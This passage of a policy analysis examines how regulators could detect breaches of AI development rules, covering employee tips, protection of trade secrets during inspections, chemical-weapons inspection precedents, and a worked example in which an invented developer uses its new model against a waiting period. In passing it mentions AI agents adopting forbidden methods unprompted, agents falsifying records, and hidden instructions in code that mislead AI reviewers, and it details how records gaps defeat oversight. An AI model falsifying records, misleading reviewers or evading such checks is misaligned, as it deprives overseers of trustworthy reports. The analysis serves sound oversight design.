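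At the office, employees could compare the company's declarations with what they know from their own work. They would read the declarations on a computer, with someone from each side in the room but unable to see the screen. A cluster manager might read that a job in May used 2,000 chips and remember that it used 5,000. She could report the discrepancy without knowing what the job was for, so the method can work even when a company keeps its teams from knowing about one another's projects.

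The two sides would agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask. An employee could describe a suspected breach and say where to look, but could not hand over code, data or model files. If inspectors pressed for trade secrets, employees could tell their employer.

The employer might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. Inspectors could check the list against publications and social media, and ask visitors questions that anyone in their job should be able to answer. Inspectors should also choose visitors based on the breach they want to find. Researchers and cluster staff may know about a hidden job on a declared cluster, while builders, chip suppliers and accountants may know about an undeclared one. Some suppliers have around 100,000 employees, so inspectors could see only those in the most relevant jobs.

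A regulator dealing with an American company could often use something simpler, such as a secure website, because the company doesn't control its employees' homes and phones.

### When fewer people know

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three earlier models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The companies defined contributors differently, and their lists probably leave out other potential witnesses, such as data centre workers.

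Agents could make these teams much smaller. Suppose everyone who knows of a breach has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 94% with 287 people, 39% with 50, and 5% with five. But colleagues influence one another, so a loyal team might stay silent for longer than this calculation implies, or one report might prompt several more.

A project that agents carry out could realistically involve only five people: an executive who approves the computing budget, a researcher who writes the instructions and a few people who run the cluster. If the agents then adopt a forbidden method on their own, perhaps nobody knows. An inspector therefore can't treat the absence of reports as evidence of compliance.

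A developer could be required to train its agents to refuse prohibited work and report it, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Someone could remove that training, but that person would become another potential witness. The number of mistaken reports may be the harder problem. If 30,000 agents each sent one mistaken report every 1,000 days, the regulator would receive 30 a day. Agents that falsify records, as some of OpenAI's did, would also be poor witnesses.

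A law could instead keep more people informed, for example by requiring several employees from different teams to read a summary of every large project that agents run and confirm that they understood it. This would take staff time, but Khanna's ban would require people to be involved in the decisions anyway.

Those people may still have money at stake. If a report led to a pause and the share price fell by 10%, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 even if the company didn't retaliate against her. Protection against retaliation wouldn't cover that loss, though a reward could. To prevent a repeat of 2024, Congress could also forbid companies from canceling or withholding shares because someone made a report. The federal bill already voids contracts that waive its protections, but AIWI wants an explicit ban on agreements that discourage people from reporting.

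Honest employees will sometimes be wrong. An engineer might report a violation after seeing a new model's name in a research log during a waiting period, without knowing that the job was a lawful security fix. SB 53 and the federal bill would protect her if her belief was reasonable. The regulator can avoid harming the company by checking the job records before announcing anything or stopping work. Rewards could also tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the report. A tip that names only a cluster and a week can still help the auditor, because it could cut the search from 100,000 jobs to a few hundred.

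## Trade secrets and security when regulators look inside

An inspector who follows up a tip will see more than the suspected job. The logs, code and transcripts that could prove a violation also record how the company trains its models, which rivals and foreign intelligence services would like to know.

### How an experiment log reveals a secret

The compute multipliers that Anthropic described to investors are secrets of this kind. A fourfold multiplier lets 25 units of computing power do the work of 100. The company could also use all 100 units to train a model that would previously have taken 400, according to Willison's transcript. Multipliers combine, so a fourfold and a 1.5-fold multiplier together let the company's chips do the work of six times as many. A fourfold multiplier would save $300 million on a training run that costs $400 million, which is Epoch AI's middle estimate for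 GPT-4.5.

Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge. The idea behind a multiplier may fit in one sentence, such as "show the model the hardest problems last", and an inspector could remember it. Stealing a model's parameters, by contrast, requires copying a very large file.

Suppose a developer gives an inspector this extract from its experiment log:

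| Job | Setting changed | Chip-hours | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1,000 | 52 |
| 2 | Learning rate | 1,000 | 51 |
| 3 | Order of training data | 1,000 | 58 |
| 4 | Order of training data | 250 | 52 |
| 5 | Order of training data | 25,000 | 71 |

Job 4 matches the score of job 1 with a quarter of the chip-hours, so the new data order makes training four times as efficient, at least at this size. Job 5 suggests the company took the result seriously enough to test it on a larger scale. Job 2 would save a rival from trying an idea that doesn't work. If the developer blacked out the second column, a reader would not know what the idea was, but could still see that a fourfold gain exists and is worth looking for.

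A leak could also weaken the ban. With a stolen technique that cut training compute to a quarter, a hidden cluster could do the work of one four times its size. A run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the Sanders-Casar threshold, could then produce a model that previously required 10²⁵. An inspecting body that collected logs from every developer would be a more attractive target for spies than any single company.

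### When no level of inspection is acceptable

Governments have long had this problem with weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models it as a game between two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other watches. In each round, the watching state either offers a settlement or takes a costly step, such as attacking or building up its own forces. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to try to arm. Inspectors are more likely than spies and satellites to detect an attempt to arm, but they may also learn where the state's defences are weak.

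A workable deal has to make cheating unprofitable. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, this means that

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given round, after which everyone can see the result, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance, *G* is what the cheater would gain from the new weapon, and *k* is the cost of an attempt.

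If λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1, then τ must be at least 22%. But the deal also has to be safe for the inspected state. Suppose access giving more than a 50% chance of detection would reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep the deal. The two states can then agree on any chance of detection between 22% and 50%. If the weapon were worth 80 to the cheater instead of 40, τ would have to be at least 67%, and no level of inspection would satisfy both states.

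Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Some agreements may therefore be possible only if inspection methods hide unrelated secrets.

Inspection and secrecy conflict most when the banned activity resembles lawful work and takes place alongside other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, which requires a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which could happen at many military bases. A limit on computing power is closer to the production ban, because inspectors can mostly count chips and running time. To enforce Khanna's ban, inspectors would have to read what researchers and agents said to each other, which makes it closer to the ban on making weapons.

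Iraq shows that refusing inspectors access doesn't prove guilt. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, and their continued suspicion contributed to the 2003 war.

The model fits a treaty such as MIRI's better than a national law, because a company can't lawfully turn away its own country's inspectors and fears leaks rather than an invasion. The model also excludes false alarms, but an AI inspectorate would get many.

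Better technology may not prevent inspections from exposing secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a US-China agreement to declare large training runs and argues that software good enough to find an undeclared run could also extract secrets from ordinary compliance reports. Even a series of totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with data on electricity use and hiring. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems could infer from the data an inspector keeps today. If it responds by sharing less, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks.

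Something similar happened in 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

Daley's argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure the effect, which could be small if inspectors collect little and delete it quickly. He proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected party can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability" and says nobody yet knows whether it would work against a hostile state.

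### Managed access at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent, because a pesticide plant may have both valuable trade secrets and equipment that could make weapons. IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, described a widely shared concern that the convention could carry a higher risk of losing confidential information than any previous arms control agreement.

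Most inspections are routine. Governments declare their relevant plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of them to check the declarations. According to the American Chemical Society, the inspectors made more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, and visited more than 2,000 industrial sites. In Britain, companies and universities that work with certain toxic chemicals must by law provide information and admit inspectors. The UK government contacts about 350 organisations each year, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

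An inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention starts with a briefing on the plant, its safety rules and its restricted areas. The inspectors can then ask questions, examine records of the declared activities and request photographs, according to guidance from India's National Authority for the convention. Escorts may watch everything the inspectors do and ask for copies of the information they gather.

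The plant can protect its secrets through managed access, in which the two sides negotiate how much inspectors see. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the rules. Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products, so that inspectors don't learn what else the sample contains. They may also limit the number of buildings inspectors enter, but the inspectors choose which ones. The treaty text in Acts Online's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* extends managed access to ordinary commercial plants.

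An AI regulator could copy most of this, but the limited sample test would suit only some rules. For a cap on computing power, a similar test could report whether a training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations and nothing else. Khanna's ban depends on who made the decisions, so there is no equivalent of a listed chemical for a test to detect.

OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets rules for collecting and protecting information from inspections. Inspectors may request only what they need and may not record unrelated information they happen to see. Plans and photographs needed only for one plant can stay locked up there. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and their general duty not to disclose secrets continues after that. The inspected country gets at least 30 days' notice before anyone new is cleared to see its information.

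Under these rules, the OPCW can punish an employee who leaks a secret, but the organisation itself is not liable, so the company whose secret was leaked still bears the loss. A developer that lost a $300 million secret would want compensation, and a national law could provide it.

### The inspection nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, routine visits cover declared plants. A member country that suspects a violation elsewhere can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever demanded one. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies reported on a 2002 workshop about this problem. The United States had accused Iran of violating the convention but had not requested an inspection, and some feared that the provision would lose credibility if it remained unused. Accusers have reason to hesitate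 because they may have to reveal their intelligence and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

Routine inspections can miss what a government hides, as Syria's chemical weapons programme shows. Inspectors verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile in 2014. In May 2026 they confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that the Assad government had concealed, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria declared.

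The timetable for a challenge inspection would also be too slow for AI. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Meanwhile, they watch the exits and can check departing vehicles. That makes it harder to remove barrels of chemicals, but a developer could delete a log in seconds or send it out over a network. An AI inspection would have to start by preserving the evidence, for example by having the regulator keep daily hashes of the developer's logs.

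### Who decides what stays secret

A country may not use secrecy to conceal a violation of the chemical weapons treaty. If it gives inspectors less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address their concern another way, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting them look into a room from the doorway. Similarly, a developer that won't hand over a training script could let one cleared expert read it.

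The treaty also separates decisions about secrecy from decisions about compliance. A country has "ultimate authority" over how secret its information is, according to the OPCW (2008). But the OPCW's governing bodies decide whether the country has complied, and they can take grave cases to the UN Security Council or General Assembly, according to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute. A country can therefore label a document secret, but doing so doesn't settle whether it has answered the accusation.

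California's SB 53 gives developers more control by letting them redact the documents they publish when needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They don't need an official's approval before redacting. Incident reports, employee reports and the summaries of internal-use risk are all exempt from public-records requests.

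A developer might use a new model in research during a waiting period, then black out the date of first use in its published report. It could argue, perhaps correctly, that rivals could learn from the date how fast it works. Readers couldn't tell whether the developer was protecting a trade secret or hiding a violation, so the attorney general would have to obtain the full text through an investigation.

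The EU's AI Act puts more of the duty of secrecy on officials. The European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model and access to the model itself, including its source code. It may request only what is strictly necessary, must protect trade secrets, and must delete the data when it no longer needs them. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This arrangement is better for detecting violations because a company can't withhold a document just because it contains trade secrets.

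A regulator also has to decide how to interpret a developer's refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal as a separate offence. The separate offence looks safer after Iraq, where poor cooperation with inspectors was taken as evidence of weapons stockpiles that were never found. A large fine would discourage refusals without declaring a developer guilty of research it may not have done.

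### Ways to check without seeing everything

Scher suggests that an AI system could review a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only its findings. For example, it might report that a script contains a new training algorithm without describing how the algorithm works. Companies already use AI code reviewers to look for bugs, but somebody would have to adapt them to the rule and show that they work. Inspectors would need proof that the tool had reviewed all the code, and a developer could hide instructions in the code to mislead it. The findings can also leak information. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility among a million, so the regulator would have to limit what inspectors can ask.

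Publishing only industry totals requires almost no new technology and keeps individual companies' figures from the public. But the protection is weak when there are only a few developers. Suppose five companies report a total of 70 units of computing power. A company that used 10 units and has good estimates adding up to 35 for three of the others can work out that the fifth used about 25. Totals are also of little use for enforcement, so they suit public reports better than inspections.

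Inspectors can read sensitive records on the developer's premises, as METR's staff did at Anthropic and OpenAI. American courts use a similar method in patent cases, where an expert for one side may read the other's source code on a computer with no internet connection. Regulators could adopt this method immediately. It prevents bulk copying, but inspectors could still remember what they read, so regulators might also bar them from working for a rival for a few years. The developer controls the computer and might show an altered file, which inspectors could detect by comparing the file's hash with one they already hold. The developer could also learn what inspectors suspect from the files they open.

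With secure computing, a person might not need to read the records. In one version, confidential computing, a chip encrypts data so that even the computer's owner can't read it, and signs a statement of which program it ran. The regulator's program could examine the logs on that chip and release only the answer. Some of these features are already common in cybersecurity. But Baker and colleagues warn that using them for verification poses unsolved technical problems, that the chip's supplier may be untrustworthy, and that developers may have to replace insecure chips.

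Another version uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. For example, the developer might prove that the jobs in a log total fewer than 10²⁵ operations without disclosing the size of any model. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, far short of a complete inspection system. Such a proof also doesn't cover jobs that the developer left out of the log.

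### Secrecy as protection and as an excuse

Developers have good reason to worry that inspections will leak their training methods, because a leaked method can't be replaced like a stolen password. Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state, and a regulator's security might be no better. If Anthropic was right that the evidence it redacted from METR's report could help others speed up AI development, publishing it could have worsened the problem that inspections are meant to address.

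But a developer with something to hide can make the same argument, and the public can't tell the difference. The argument is also a weaker reason to refuse a cleared inspector than to refuse to publish. Developers already trust many of their own employees with sensitive research, some of whom later join competitors. Anthropic told investors that it has compute multipliers and how much an example multiplier would save, without revealing how any of them work. It could tell a regulator when it found each one, which model it used and who proposed the experiment, while keeping the method secret.

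Those facts would often be enough to decide whether an inspector needs to look further under Khanna's ban or Amodei's waiting period. The MIRI agreement is harder to check this way because the training method itself may be illegal. A person or program that both sides trust would have to examine the method, which is the information developers have the strongest case for restricting.

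## A worked example: a developer breaks a 90-day waiting period

Larkfield is an invented AI developer, and the figures about it below are also invented. It has 100,000 chips and has just finished training a new model, L7. Suppose a law modelled on Amodei's proposal bars Larkfield for 90 days from using L7 to help build a more capable model. Larkfield may still test L7 and use it for security work. It must keep dated logs, file a quarterly report, signed by executives, on how staff use each model, and admit an auditor after the 90 days.

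L7 finishes training on day 0. On day 20, the six people who choose training data for the next model, L8, tell L7 to design and run their experiments. They know the rule, but L8 is behind schedule. L7 proposes a mixture of prose, code and mathematics, trains a small model on it, and uses the result to choose the next mixture. By day 90 it has run 35 experiments of about 20,000 chip-hours each.

### Traces in the logs

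On day 20, the servers running L7 begin to log requests from the data team's agents. Larkfield's server engineers could notice this the same day. The regulator receives a copy of the logs every 30 days, so it could first notice on day 30. The requests could also come from a lawful test, because evaluators measure whether L7 can do AI research by giving it research tasks. Suppose 2,400 of L7's sessions before day 90 involve training code, and 400 of them belong to the data team. A reviewer who flagged all 2,400 would be right one time in six. The reviewer could identify the data team's sessions by checking how the results were used, since evaluators only record a score, while the data team puts its best mixture into the training settings for L8.

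The agents also put the model's name on the code they write. Anyone who works in the codebase can see these labels immediately, and the regulator gets them with the monthly logs. Where AI writes most of the code, a label showing only that AI wrote it means little. The name "L7" is more informative, but L7 may lawfully repair security flaws in the training software, and there could be many such repairs. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its recent delay.

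Each experiment also appears in the queue for the computing cluster, with a start time, an account and a purpose such as "L8 data mix". Cluster staff see the entry immediately. The regulator can ask for the queue at any time but has no particular reason to open these 35 entries among the 100,000 jobs from the 90-day period. The data team ran similar experiments with an older model before day 20, and the queue does not show which model designed a job.

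The regulator receives the compute account on day 105, although Larkfield's own planners see totals every month. The 35 experiments used 700,000 chip-hours, or 0.4% of what Larkfield's chips could supply between day 20 and day 90. This use would not look odd, because the team would have run experiments anyway. L7's own running time is a better clue. If it rises by 40% on day 20 while Larkfield declares only testing and security work, an inspector could ask why, but an extra round of security tests would explain the rise equally well.

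### Reports, signatures and people

Larkfield files its quarterly report on day 105. A compliance officer compiled it from forms that each team filled in, and the data team's manager entered the use of L7 as "evaluation". At another company, a manager who thought the experiments were testing L7 could honestly have given the same answer. California's current law would not require the entry. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists recursive self-improvement among the problems the state still has to respond to. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a company to game.

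Two executives sign for the report the same day. They have ordered a search of the logs, but the search counted the data team's sessions as evaluation because the manager had labeled them that way. The regulator therefore learns nothing new about the breach from the signatures. If other evidence turns up, the signatures become useful because the regulator can ask two named people what they searched for and what they found, although the executives may truthfully answer that they believed the form.

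The auditor arrives on day 120 and reads a random sample of 300 of the 100,000 jobs. The chance that it includes at least one of the 35 is 1 − (1 − 0.00035)³⁰⁰, or about 10%. If it does, the transcript shows L7 proposing the mixture. A researcher might reply that the older model wrote the plan and L7 only checked the code. To test this, the auditor needs the earlier plan and the settings for L8, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators access like an employee's, but according to thezvi they have not fully delivered it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

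Colleagues could notice the breach from day 21. The six team members know about it, an engineer working on L8 sees finished experiment plans arrive overnight, and a cluster manager sees L7's name beside the data team's jobs. Scher observes that researchers benefit from recording their ideas, so there are probably notes and messages too. But anyone outside the team could reasonably assume the lawyers had approved the work, and an employee might worry about being dismissed for reporting it.

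Only the monthly logs and a colleague's tip could reach the regulator before day 90. The other evidence arrives after L7 has finished its work on L8.

### The chance of detection

Suppose a review of the access logs and code labels has a 0.5 probability of revealing the breach, the compute accounts 0.2, the auditor's sample 0.1 and a whistleblower 0.3. The quarterly report and the signatures have no separate probabilities because they reflect only what Larkfield believes or wants the regulator to believe.

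If the four methods are independent, the failure of one makes no other failure more likely. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.748

or about 75%.

The whistleblower figure is the easiest to compare with real cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers. Tips exposed 43% of them, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employe​es' tips exposed roughly 24% of the cases. This is near the assumed 30%, but the study includes only frauds that somebody discovered, and an employee may be more willing to report a thief than a project that benefits the company.

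Tips may also come late. The typical fraud in the ACFE study lasted 12 months before detection, and only a third lasted less than six months, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. Larkfield's breach lasts 70 days, so the 0.3 should include tips that arrive after the waiting period, when the regulator can punish the breach but not prevent it.

### When the records fail together

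The calculation assumes that Larkfield's records are complete. Suppose instead that everything Larkfield gives the regulator comes from its archive, and that one group of servers has never sent its records there. The log reviewer then has no requests from those servers to read. The compute account still balances, because the archive's list of chips omits those servers too. The auditor draws 300 jobs from a list that doesn't contain the 35.

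If there is a 40% chance of a gap like this, the joint chance of detection becomes

0.6 × 0.748 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.569

or about 57%. With complete records all four methods can work, and with incomplete ones only the whistleblower can.

Most of the drop occurs because log review, compute accounts and the auditor's sample each work less often. If they had the same lower success rates but failed independently, the joint chance would be 59%, only slightly higher. The shared weakness becomes much more important when the regulator tries to improve its chances by adding methods. However many reviews of Larkfield's records it adds, it cannot do better than

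0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

because a perfect review still fails when the records are missing. Three more record reviews, each with a 0.5 chance of finding the breach in complete records, would raise the total from 57% to 70%. A single additional method with a chance of only 0.3 would do the same if it didn't need Larkfield's records.

Improving the records also helps. Halving the risk of a gap from 40% to 20% would raise the joint chance to 66% without any new method. The regulator could compare the archive with chip suppliers' bills or power meter readings, which might reveal the missing servers. In this example, if a breach has occurred and log review, compute accounts and the auditor have all missed it, there is a 65% chance that the records are incomplete, so checking the archive for gaps would be more useful than rereading it.

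The 40% is invented, like the other figures, but such a gap is plausible. ACFE found that more than half of the frauds it studied occurred because the employer lacked internal controls or someone overrode them. Missing controls can make a violation easier and leave less evidence of it.

Whistleblowing may not be fully independent either, because a company that neglects its records may also discourage staff from raising concerns. If the chance of a tip fell to 10% whenever the records were incomplete, the joint chance would drop to 49%. Incomplete records would also make it harder for the regulator to prove what the whistleblower had reported, although a tip about missing servers would tell the regulator where to look.

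### An honest mistake and an undeclared site

Now suppose nobody at Larkfield meant to break the rule. The data team's agents use whichever model the menu entry "research-default" points to. On day 20, an engineer points that entry at L7 for a security test, without realising that the data team uses it too. The team thinks it is still using the older model.

Whistleblowing would contribute little, because no one knows of a violation to report. A colleague who noticed the mistake would probably tell the team, which could stop and inform the regulator itself. The quarterly report and the signatures are wrong, but no one knowingly lied, so a penalty for doing so wouldn't apply. Together, the methods that use Larkfield's records would find the mistake 64% of the time if those records were complete, or 38% of the time with the same 40% risk of a gap. The menu could create the gap. If the logs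 contain only "research-default", the reviewer, the compute accountant and the auditor would all miss the change of model. Logging a hash of the model's parameters with every request would prevent this, and an automatic check could stop the first forbidden request on day 20.

Detection is less likely if the team runs L7 and the 35 experiments at an undeclared site, on rented chips that the regulator doesn't know about. Log review, compute accounts and the auditor's sample would not find the work, because they start from the systems Larkfield has declared. There might still be a record of L7's files leaving the declared servers, but the regulator would have to look for it. Otherwise, detection depends on the whistleblower, with a 30% chance, or perhaps less if fewer colleagues know.

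| Method | Deliberate breach | Honest mistake | Undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and code review | 0.5 | 0.5 | Drops out |
| Compute accounts | 0.2 | 0.2 | Drops out |
| Auditor's sample | 0.1 | 0.1 | Drops out |
| Whistleblower | 0.3 | Drops out | 0.3 |
| Joint chance with complete records | 75% | 64% | 30% |
| Joint chance with a 40% risk of a gap | 57% | 38% | 30% |

The regulator could also search for the site from outside, but the site could be small, since about 500 chips could finish the 35 experiments in 58 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that investigators could not fully rule out hidden facilities as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. It estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to the companies that own them. Many of the others could probably be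 traced too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If an outside search had a 5% chance of finding Larkfield's 500 chips, the combined chance of detection would rise only from 30% to about 34%.

Staff interviews could also reach a colleague who has noticed something but would not come forward alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates such interviews as highly feasible within a year.

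### The methods compared

The delays below run from day 20, when the breach begins, to the regulator's first realistic chance to see the evidence. The ratings for cost and false positives are rough judgements for a company like Larkfield.

| Method | What it observes | Delay | Cost | False positives | Dependence on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and code review | Which model handled a request or wrote a file | 10 days | High to set up, lower afterwards | Many, because lawful tests and security work look similar | Very high |
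| Experiment queue | Which jobs ran, when and under whose account | Short, if the regulator knows which entry to open | Low | Many, because the entries don't show who designed a job | Very high |
| Compute accounts | Chip-hours for each job and model | 85 days | Moderate | Some, from ordinary changes in workload | High, but lower with suppliers' bills and power meters |
| Quarterly report | What the developer states about its models | 85 days | Low | Few | Complete |
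| Executives' signatures | What named people know or have searched for | 85 days | Low, apart from the search | Few | Complete, though penalties encourage checking |
| Auditor's sample | The full history of a few hundred jobs | 100 days or more | High, because it takes skilled staff | Few, because the auditor can question the people involved | High, because the developer supplies the list of jobs |
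| Whistleblower | What colleagues see and hear | From 1 day, but a tip may never come | Low, unless there are rewards | Some, from misunderstandings | Low for finding a breach, higher for proving it |
| Search for undeclared sites | Chip sales, electricity use and buildings | Unpredictable | High | Many, because lawful data centres leave the same traces | Low |
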